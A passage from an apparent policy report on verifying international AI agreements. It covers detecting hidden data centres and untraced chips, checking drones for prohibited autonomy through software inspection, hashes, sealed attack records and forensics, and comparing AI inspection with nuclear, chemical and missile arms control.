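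Analysts can do this work without access to the country. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured traces in an image of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which also uses company disclosures, estimates that the site has 170 MW of power for its computers, far above the 10 MW threshold, and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats open data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

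The computing power that fits under a threshold in megawatts also depends on the chips used. The Horinger site has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240, based on Epoch AI's estimates of 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. A 10 MW building could therefore hold roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents with the Huawei chips used at Horinger, or 12,000 with the chips used in Abilene.

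Epoch's database covers a quickly growing share of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten found that its sites held 15 per cent. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch put the share at 26 per cent on 31 March 2026, and its estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is missing because Epoch concentrates on large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, not because it was concealed. The 96 sites in the database average about 157 MW, and Epoch says that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Most of a treaty's difficult cases would be among these smaller sites.

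### Electricity records and other sensors

An electricity company's records can reveal a load that stays high all day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, a count that probably misses many corporate and Chinese sites. Investigators could work through a list of that length, even after adding the cryptocurrency mines and factories with similar loads. The same study estimates 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but millions of other American businesses use electricity on that scale, so the records no longer help investigators single out a building of that size.

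Investigators also need someone to give them the records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could obtain grid data through espionage if the other side refused to share it. They think total energy use could give a reasonable estimate of the FLOPs a site performs, but only for large violations. As with declared sites, the estimate depends on what the chips are doing.

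Infrared images are another check, which Wasil and colleagues consider particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is difficult to mask. Heat can reveal that a building uses a lot of energy, but not whether it uses that energy for AI training or another process. Infrared images are therefore mainly useful in combination with other evidence. For example, a building that looks ordinary in a photograph may give off far too much heat for its stated purpose.

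Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site that signals intelligence could find. The heavy data traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the building, while traffic entering or leaving the building is modest and intermittent. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country. They may be most useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot photograph.

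### Counting the chips that were sold

Investigators can also start with the number of chips sold and subtract those whose owners they can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to count 20.2 million chips sold, of which 15.7 million belong to identified companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to "Other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

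They call these units chips, but the total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), and the number of physical chips is different. Epoch was already using this figure in spring 2026, so the figure does not include later sales.

According to the *Methodology* for its ownership figures, Epoch AI divided up chip sales using company accounts, Nvidia's statements about its largest customers and analysts' estimates. It did not trace individual chips to their buyers. "Other" is mostly what remains after this division. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, firms that buy their own machines, and scientific laboratories among these owners. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data centres. The label "China" means that Chinese companies bought the chips through official channels, not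 that the government owns or hides them.

An untraced chip is therefore not evidence of a hidden site. The gap in the inventory has several possible parts:

untraced chips = chips of unlisted owners + chips in storage or transit + scrapped chips + estimating errors + hidden chips

The last term could be zero, however large the total is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes delivered chips that may not yet be running and does not subtract retired ones. In most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. In April 2026 Epoch found that an error had inflated its figure for "Other" by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent of the total. A month earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales, it had cut its estimate for one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. Each correction was about as large as the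 supposed gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a still wider range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, for chips smuggled into China through 2025.

If the other figures are right, the gap sets an upper limit on how many untraced chips a violator could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten use it as a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster. But this assumes that all chips with identified owners are in known places, and Epoch's ownership figures do not show where chips are. A company recorded as owning two million chips could keep 20,000 of them in an undeclared building, and those would still count among the 15.7 million traced chips. An inventory for a treaty would need to record locations as well as owners.

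It would also need to record who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 while owning very little of that hardware. Investigators who knew which cloud company owned a cluster would not know from that alone who was training a model on it.

Even a sound upper bound of a million H100-equivalents would be far too loose for the strictest proposals. At the speeds assumed above, a million H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes. A thousand could do so in a month. That is 0.005 per cent of the 20.2 million, and no inventory built from company accounts is that accurate. The bound is more informative for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, since breaking that limit in a month would take the entire million.

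Customs and financial records could narrow the search. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import many more AI chips than their declared sites need, and having banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. Using customs records, Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Such records can point to a country or a buyer, but investigators still have to find the building that holds the chips.

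### Why the search gets harder each year

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. It also puts the growth in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. If both trends continued and the training time stayed the same, the site would shrink as follows.

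| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with the newest chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 3,300 | 2.1 MW |
| 2 | 1,100 | 0.4 MW |
| 3 | 370 | 0.09 MW |

In three years, the site would shrink from one that satellites can probably find to one that could fit in a shipping container. If the parties kept lowering the FLOP limit to keep this model out of reach, they would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Even under a fixed limit, more efficient chips would make violations harder to find, because a run that needed 10 MW today would need about 2.4 MW in three years.

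The table is a rough projection. The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate, and it could fall if an agreement restricted research or rise if AI systems did more of the research. A violator whose only chips dated from before the agreement would not benefit from newer hardware, so its site would draw 0.37 MW in the third year, which is four times the figure in the table but still far below 10 MW.

Distributed training also makes undeclared data centres harder to find. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. Each would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect a state could accept the extra cost of splitting the run. The size of the whole project would then be a poor guide to how easily inspectors could find its individual sites.

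Epoch AI finds that compute at the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Public databases may therefore cover a growing share of the world's compute, even as the smallest site capable of a violation becomes harder to find.

### Searching for buildings or following chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track chips rather than data centres. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide sites with 5,000 of them. A search for data centres would also turn up many unrelated to AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use when they wrote in 2024. Some would house classified government systems that no state wants to show to foreigners. Chip production, by contrast, depends on fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could begin tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction,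 but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

The main difficulty with Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is that tracking chips at the factory cannot locate those already sold. They write that if tracking works, verifiers need to complete the search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. If that search fails, however, verifiers monitor only the chips that owners choose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten still do not recommend concentrating research on the search, because progress there may be harder than on tracking or monitoring.

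The two papers differ less than their emphasis suggests. Tracking chips is the better method for new production. For older chips, investigators must combine sales records with a search for buildings, and neither method is likely to find a well-hidden group of a thousand chips.

Better algorithms could more than make up for hidden chips wearing out. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would be as useful for training after four years as 81,000 at the start. Even if half the chips had failed, the rest would be equivalent to about 40,000. Waiting for the hidden chips to age would help only if algorithms improved much more slowly.

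### People who know about a hidden site

An informant can reveal things that a photograph or meter cannot, such as what a cluster is training and who ordered it. Wasil and colleagues include employees, contractors and local residents among the potential informants. They propose secure anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and payment for information that proves correct. They base the proposal on the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three informants received $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million in 2016.

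Paying and protecting whistleblowers would work best against a company that hid chips from its own government. If the government were responsible, domestic protection would be worth little, and whistleblowers could not count on a share of a fine that the state would have to impose on itself. Another member of the agreement would have to provide the money and a safe place to live. Wasil and colleagues call for international cooperation on protecting whistleblowers across borders but do not work out how it would operate.

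They also warn that a determined state could stop employees from contacting a verifier. Regular in-person interviews would help, but inspectors cannot arrange them at a site they do not know about. Inspectors could instead interview staff at declared sites about colleagues who have left. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two of the proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a hidden project needs skilled people.

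Protecting employees who report a site can be useful even if most of them still stay silent. Suppose 30 people know about a site and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 26 per cent. If better protection raised each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 60 per cent. If only ten people knew, it would fall back to 26 per cent, so this source also becomes less reliable as sites shrink. Real chances would not be independent, because a state would choose the staff for their loyalty and could threaten them all with the same punishment.

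## Checking weapons for prohibited autonomy, before use and after an attack

An inspector who gets into a hidden data centre can at least count its chips, but examining an armed drone's hardware may not show whether the drone is forbidden. A forbidden drone can have the same airframe, camera, radio and explosive as a permitted one and differ only in its software. A single drone could even hold both versions, with a setting that switches between them.

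Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a remotely controlled weapon may already find, track and rank possible targets by computer, leaving only the final "go" to a person. Making it autonomous could then take only a software switch.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself. Inspecting the software would give only brief reassurance because, as he notes, the owner could upload a different program soon afterwards. He also expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as much too intrusive. At least one government has since taken the position he expected. In September 2026, Türkiye told the CCW expert group that nobody should read the group's final report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according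 to an automatic United Nations transcript.

A weapon's capabilities do not show how it was used in a particular attack. A state may own a drone with an autonomous mode and never switch it on. Inspections before use mostly produce evidence of capability, while investigations after an attack can produce evidence of use. Which kind of evidence matters more depends on what the treaty forbids.

### What inspectors could examine before use

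Verification would be easiest if states banned all armed uncrewed vehicles. Altmann points out that inspectors could then look for bomb bays, machine guns or attachment points for weapons under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he did not expect them to give up these weapons. If a treaty permits remotely controlled weapons, bomb bays, guns and attachment points no longer indicate a violation.

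Altmann still sees a use for visible features. He proposes that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely operated weapons, open their bases to inspectors and let observers watch manoeuvres. European states have exchanged similar data on tanks under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. Investigators could later compare a recovered drone with the declared types. Observers at an exercise might also notice three operators apparently controlling sixty vehicles, which would justify a closer look.

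A treaty could go further and require every armed drone to have a control link and to hold fire unless it receives a fresh human command. Inspectors could test this by cutting the link during a demonstration and checking whether the drone still attacks, but the result would apply only to the software installed that day. The requirement would also make drones less useful when their signal is jammed. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, lists the ability to operate after losing the signal among the attractions of autonomy. States that face heavy jamming would therefore have the strongest reason to reject a mandatory link or to bypass it secretly.

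The treaty would also have to define what counts as a human decision. Gubrud and Altmann criticise a US Defense Department directive that relies on an operator "selecting" the target without saying what this involves. It could mean placing a cursor on the target, or only saying "go" when the computer displays a single group. They suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. The commander would also need enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. A demonstration could show inspectors whether the console requires two actions, but not whether an operator in combat would think before taking them.

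States can also examine their own weapons through legal reviews, which assess whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to conduct these reviews. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, would extend them to later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, such as an update that adds an autonomous mode. But the draft encourages only a voluntary exchange of practices, subject to military and commercial secrecy, so other states might learn how a government conducts its reviews without seeing the findings.

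Reviews and design documents would be more useful if states had to deposit sealed copies before deploying a weapon. Suppose the documents describe an operator approving every strike, but investigators later recover a drone of that type with a mode that needs no approval. The investigators could then show that the documents were false or that the state had changed the weapon without a new review, even if they couldn't show which mode the drone had used.

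Test records could reveal some secret programmes. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials under full autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide them. But Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that choose their own targets. The two arguments apply to different weapons. A swarm designed to sink warships would need trials at sea with many vehicles, which satellites or informants might detect, but a team could use an ordinary field to test a small drone that dives at anything shaped like a tank.

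### Restricting which software can order an attack

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a way to inspect a weapon without exposing all of its software. The subsystems of a military drone, for example, include navigation, communications, fuel management and weapon release. These would be divided into "verification zones", which inspectors can examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed to them. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

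To check that a person controls the use of force, inspectors would trace every source of instructions to the drone's weapon-release subsystem. The drone would pass if instructions could come only from an open zone under human control, but fail if any could come from a closed zone, because AI might then be able to fire the weapon.

The designers could enforce this separation by leaving out any physical connection between the AI and the weapon, or by routing all instructions through a short program that authenticates the sender and rejects unauthorised commands. Mittelsteadt calls this program a verification checkpoint. Inspectors would find it much easier to understand than the rest of the drone's code.

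One version of the checkpoint would accept target coordinates from an AI system but block its order to fire. A person would have to authorise the attack, but might know only the target's coordinates. Inspectors could confirm where the order came from, but not whether the operator had made a real choice.

The scheme also fits some drones better than others. A large drone that releases missiles has a separate firing mechanism to inspect, but when a small drone flies its explosive into the target, its navigation software can carry out the attack. Designers might put the checkpoint on the fuse instead, but an operator who armed the fuse at launch would have approved the flight without necessarily choosing the target. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many current systems are too interconnected to divide easily. He expects states would have to introduce the changes gradually in new designs and might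 have to accept some cybersecurity risk.

Inspectors who aren't allowed to read any code could look for chips designed to run AI. Mittelsteadt considers this a useful first check for large autonomous vehicles, which need fast processing. But ordinary processors can also run AI, and may be enough for a small drone.

To detect changes made after an inspection, Mittelsteadt proposes using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a mathematical function calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. In his example, one common function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Inspectors could keep the hash of an approved program, without keeping the program itself, and compare it with a hash taken at their next visit. A device on the drone could also transmit hashes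 between visits.

A different hash would show that someone had changed the software, but not whether the new version was illegal. If a military updated its drones every two weeks to resist new jamming, inspectors would have to approve 26 versions a year. A matching hash would be convincing only if trusted equipment had calculated it from everything that could control the weapon. Otherwise, the drone could report the approved hash while running another program. Mittelsteadt also suggests monitoring the electromagnetic radiation that computers emit as they run, since unusual patterns could indicate a change. He says engineers still need to study all these proposals.

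### Keeping a sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid the problem of proving that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Their proposal would have states show afterwards that a person ordered each attack. It relies on an international treaty organisation and on "glass boxes", recording devices whose hardware and software are open to examination. Altmann's later article refines the procedure:

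1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons. The organisation checks the glass boxes on the weapons and at the control stations.
2. During an attack, the control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before target selection until shortly after the order to attack.
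3. The station's glass box stores a hash of this recording with the time of the order. Together they form a "use of force identifier". The state keeps the recording.
4. The weapon records the moment it fires, and its own glass box stores a hash of its data.
5. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its identifier to the weapon, which stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
6. The organisation collects the identifiers during inspections or over a secure connection. Months later, when the information no longer has military value, it can request the recording and calculate the hash again.

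If the hashes match, the state has handed over the same recording that it sealed at the time. The order must also precede the shot. If the station sealed an order at 10:15:20 and the weapon fired at 10:15:23, the sequence would support the claim that a person ordered the attack. A shot at 10:15:18 would mean that the weapon fired before the order, unless one of the clocks was wrong.

The hash protects a recording only after the glass box has sealed it. Before then, a state could feed in old footage of an operator's hands while software generated the commands, so inspectors would have to secure the cameras and controls as well as the glass box. A bored operator might also approve every target the computer suggested, and the recording would be genuine even though human control was very poor. Examiners might notice 200 approvals at two-second intervals, but a single quick approval would be harder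 to judge.

Missing records are another problem. An unregistered drone would leave none, so the treaty organisation would learn of its attack only from other evidence. Enemy fire could also destroy a control station before anyone copied its recordings. Treating every missing record as a violation would penalise honest units that came under attack, but violators could falsely claim battlefield loss if the treaty accepted every such claim. Sending the identifiers promptly to a national server, an option Altmann includes for more frequent access, would preserve the hashes, but the recordings would need a separate backup.

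Drones that destroy themselves when they strike can't send back their recordings. Altmann would have them transmit their data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would calculate both hashes. This requires a working connection when jamming is likely to be worst. He says the rules for these weapons still need work, as do those for automatic defences against incoming missiles, which he and Gubrud would exempt under strict conditions. He also calls for systematic research into cheating.

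Even if there are too many attacks to examine them all, the organisation can check a random sample of the recordings. Suppose a state has made a million drone attacks, 300 of them autonomous, and the organisation examines 1 per cent of the recordings. The chance that the sample includes at least one autonomous attack is 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). At an hour per recording, examining the 10,000 recordings would take about six people one year. The calculation assumes that the state recorded all of its attacks and that examiners would recognise an autonomous one.

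Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little compared with the weapons, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks and could use existing software for the hashes. The added equipment may well be affordable, but protecting it against a government that owns the weapon and controls its operators is a harder engineering problem, which Altmann leaves largely to future research.

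### Investigating an attack without sealed records

No state currently has to keep such records for others to examine, so an investigator would have to start with whatever remained after the attack. Kallenborn sees an opportunity in the huge number of drones that armies now lose. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million, and investigators can recover some of the wreckage.

Investigators would first photograph the site, document who had handled the drone's wreckage, and copy any surviving memory before switching anything on. These precautions matter because the side that suffered the attack will often find the drone first and has an interest in the result. They could then examine the hardware, reverse-engineer the software, and compare flight logs and video with radio recordings and witness accounts. They could also ask the suspected state for its orders and operator records.

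| Finding | What it would support | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No receiver for remote commands | Nobody controlled the drone in flight | A person may have entered the target's coordinates before launch |
| No AI chip | The drone may have been unable to recognise targets | An ordinary processor may have been enough |
| Target-recognition software | The drone could identify certain objects | An operator may have chosen the object that it attacked |
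| Flight log and video | The route, the timing and what the camera saw | Who chose the target, if the log contains no commands |
| Active radio link until impact | An operator could have sent commands | The operator may only have watched |
| Jamming before impact | The operator probably had no contact at the end | The operator may have chosen the target earlier |
| A reaction too fast for a person | A computer started the attack | A person may have approved that target in advance |
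| Hundreds of drones attacking together | Individual pilots probably did not steer them all | The drones may have followed programmed routes |
| Operator records | A named person claims to have ordered the attack | Someone may have written or altered the records later |

Kallenborn regards the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomous capabilities, but Mittelsteadt warns that small drones may be autonomous without one. Mittelsteadt's caution seems justified for the cheap drones that investigators are most likely to recover. Testing the recovered software on the same processor would provide better evidence than the type of chip.

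It is easier to judge whether a swarm is autonomous when it reacts to events. Kallenborn notes that hundreds of drones could follow GPS routes that people programmed beforehand, which is not the kind of autonomy that most concerns arms controllers. Preprogrammed routes would be a harder explanation to sustain if the drones changed course after their targets moved. Altmann suggests looking for several groups of drones acting independently in a way that would require an unrealistic number of operators.

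Findings can be much stronger evidence together than alone when their timing is compared. Suppose a nearby receiver shows that jamming cut a drone's control link at 14:02:10. The drone's video shows a truck leaving a shed at 14:02:40, and its flight log shows that the drone turned towards the truck four seconds later. Its memory contains no coordinates for that spot. An operator could not have seen the truck emerge and ordered the attack over that link.

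The operator might, however, have seen the truck enter the shed and told the drone to wait for it. The mission file could show whether that happened. The clocks also have to agree. If the drone's clock was 40 seconds fast, the truck really appeared at 14:02:00 and the drone turned at 14:02:04, when the operator could still have been in control. Investigators could check the drone's clock against an event that other cameras also recorded, such as an explosion.

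Military drones are difficult to examine. Kallenborn says forensic laboratories may already have reference data for common commercial models, but not for military ones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Intercepted orders could provide some of the missing evidence. Government policies and training manuals would be weaker evidence, because a military may train soldiers to use an autonomous mode that nobody switched on in the attack under investigation.

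### Libya in 2020 and the war in Ukraine

The best-known suspected use of an autonomous weapon against people involved a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that the drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers (quoted in Kallenborn). Ismail Demir, then head of Türkiye's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

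The panel's words could describe a drone that searched for soldiers by itself, but "hunted down" and "remotely engaged" also fit an operator attacking from a distance while watching a video feed. Demir's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because he had an interest in denying the allegation, and acknowledging a capability doesn't prove that it was used. In 2024, Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya.

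Wreckage could have shown whether the drone had target-recognition software. A flight log, compared with radio recordings, might have shown whether an operator still had contact when the drone selected its target. Investigators would still have needed the mission settings to rule out that someone had entered the target earlier. No treaty required the drone's users to preserve any of this evidence or hand it over. The allegation therefore remains a suspicion under the standard for a clear breach. Proof of autonomy alone would not have established a breach, because no treaty specifically banned autonomous weapons.

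Claims about autonomous weapons have become more definite since then, but the public evidence for individual attacks has not improved as much. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from early models that might have been used in Libya and, in 2023, in Ukraine. In 2026 Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote that autonomous weapons were causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In September 2026, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported growing alarm about the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

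Neither Blanchard nor Reuters identifies an attack by date, place and weapon, or gives evidence that a machine chose the target. Their statements are reasons to investigate but do not document a breach. The disagreement may also come partly from different uses of the word "autonomous". Some drones use machine vision to stay on target during the final approach. Such a drone falls outside the definition used here if an operator chose the target first, but someone watching it strike after losing its radio link might call it autonomous.

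### Whether evidence after an attack is enough

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann quotes it, and recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements. Altmann agrees that inspectors can't rule out an autonomous mode in advance, but he argues that after an attack, sealed records can show with adequate certainty whether a person controlled it.

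Mittelsteadt cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who considered verification effective if it detected a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Examining records months later would not meet this standard if a state opened a war with a hidden autonomous swarm and destroyed its opponent's air force on the first day. For weapons with that potential, Gubrud and Altmann themselves call for stronger measures and mention national technical means.

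Evidence gathered after attacks is better suited to proving repeated violations than single ones. If investigators had a 5 per cent chance of proving that any given attack was autonomous, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of proving at least one out of 100 (1 − 0.95^100), provided the chances were independent. In practice they may not be, because encryption that defeated investigators once could defeat them every time.

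Kallenborn expects forensics to encourage responsible norms and deter especially serious violations, but not to stop all use. Mittelsteadt adds that verification can discourage a violator who is unsure of escaping detection. For either effect, governments must believe that a finding against them will lead to penalties.

States have also accepted weapons bans without a reliable way to inspect for violations. Gubrud and Altmann say that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers despite the lack of compliance measures. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) adds the example of the Mine Ban Treaty, under which a mine's legality depends on human control. The treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off but does not cover those that a soldier detonates remotely.

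These precedents weaken the argument that a ban is pointless without advance verification. But they don't show that rivals would trust one another with autonomous weapons, which could offer a much larger military advantage than expanding bullets. The commission's objection holds against a promise that no weapon has a hidden autonomous mode, but is less persuasive against a requirement that people control each attack, if states also agree to keep sealed records. Without those records, investigators may occasionally prove a violation, but they often won't be able to rule out an earlier human decision.

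### What the CCW experts agreed in 2026

The CCW expert group's text leaves most compliance work to individual states. Under its December 2025 draft, states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations and train operators. They should also have a responsible chain of command and ways to deactivate the weapons in time. States would have to use their own internal procedures to investigate incidents that might violate the law of war. The draft did not provide for international inspectors, a treaty organisation or a sealed record of each attack.

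The later July draft came closer to a record-keeping duty. It required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Negotiators could have used traceability as a basis for requiring records that connect an attack to human decisions. The ICRC urged states to keep this provision.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted in early September no longer mentions any of these four properties, or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

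The group's chair had already removed another paragraph from the revised draft he presented on 3 September. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria regretted the deletion and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Under the December version of that provision, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. The chair also shortened one of the final paragraphs to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The final paragraph of the December draft covered investigating incidents, so this change may have weakened that provision too.

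On 4 September the chair explained that the definition in the adopted text depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not escape the definition by calling an autonomous mode secondary. But a capability that exists only in software is the hardest thing for inspectors to verify.

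The chair also distinguished between a particular group of targets that military personnel have identified and a general category from which the weapon chooses for itself. On this reading, an order to attack one identified column of tanks differs from an order to attack any tank in an area. Investigators might find the same image-recognition program in drones sent on either mission, so they would need the mission order to tell which kind of order the drone had been given. At least as the chair later summarised it, the text does not oblige states to give outsiders that order.

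His summary, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers the definition, existing law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and accountability. It does not mention international verification. The text is non-binding, but experts can draw on it for the instrument they are due to develop in 2027 and 2028. They could restore traceability and add a duty to preserve records, but only by consensus. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes.

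## How AI verification differs from nuclear, chemical and missile inspection

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement borrow heavily from older arms control, whose tools were developed for physical objects and include registers of declared sites, seals, cameras and visits at short notice. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) opens with the example of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside the factory and watched every truck leave the gate, to confirm that none carried the SS-20, a missile that a 1987 treaty had banned. A missile of that size has to leave by truck, but a model's weights can be sent out of a data centre over a cable, where inspectors at the gate would not see them.

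### What inspectors have to find

The table compares three things covered by older agreements with three that matter for AI. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb.

| | Fissile material | Chemical agents | Missiles | AI chips | Model weights | Weapon software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | Yes, by serial number | Only the copies they know of | Only the copies they know of |
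| Does its appearance reveal its status? | Tests show the type of material, not its purpose | Tests identify the agent | Usually | No | No | No |
| Can the owner copy it? | No | No, but a recipe can spread | No | No | Yes, like any file | Yes, like any file |
| How common is lawful use? | Common in power stations, rare at bomb grade | Rare for nerve agents, common for ingredients | Rare outside armed forces | Very common | Very common | Common if remote control is legal |
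| Who owns it? | States and licensed companies | States; industry owns the ingredients | Armed forces | Mostly companies | Companies, and anyone who downloads them | Armed forces and suppliers |
| How fast can the owner misuse it? | Days to a year | At once if loaded in weapons | Minutes if ready to launch | Hours to months | At once | As fast as an update |
| Does removal undo the harm? | Largely, until the state makes more | Largely, unless someone has used it | Largely, until the state builds more | It stops training but leaves finished models | No, if a copy remains | No, if a copy remains |

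AI chips most resemble fissile material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, can be measured in quantity and come from few suppliers. But misusing chips takes more space. Eight kilograms of plutonium, the amount nuclear inspectors plan their work around, fill less than half a litre. A thousand H100s, which could exceed 10^24 FLOP in a month, draw about a megawatt and need chillers outside the building.

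Plutonium is radioactive, so detectors at a border can pick it up. Nuclear work also leaves traces, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, takes environmental samples that can reveal undeclared material. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), credit the agency's combination of methods with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment in the early 2000s. Scher and colleagues note that member states also gave the agency intelligence in the Iranian case.

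Chips leave no such residue. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. If nobody recorded what the chips did, an inspection a week later may be too late to detect a violation. The paper therefore calls for technology that monitors computation in real time and, ideally, prevents violations.

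Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a computing cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is almost enough to establish a violation, but inspectors who find a cluster would still have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The contrast is slightly overstated, because chemical inspectors also deal with ordinary industry, where chemicals such as thiodiglycol can be used to make either ink or mustard gas. A fixed FLOP limit would also mean that inspectors didn't have to judge danger, because negotiators would have to do so when they chose the limit.

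Military missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites to verify a proposed freeze, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for both, but Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in silos and space rockets had grown larger, so the two governments could agree on limits and check them by satellite. Clusters that can run finished models but not train new ones would similarly separate lawful from unlawful AI work, though that separation may not last if developers learn to train over slow connections.

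Private ownership makes AI harder to inspect than missiles. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026) write that private laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. An inspectorate would also have to compete with those laboratories for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. They add that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures because AI changes every 6 to 24 months. By contrast, the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, largely still work.

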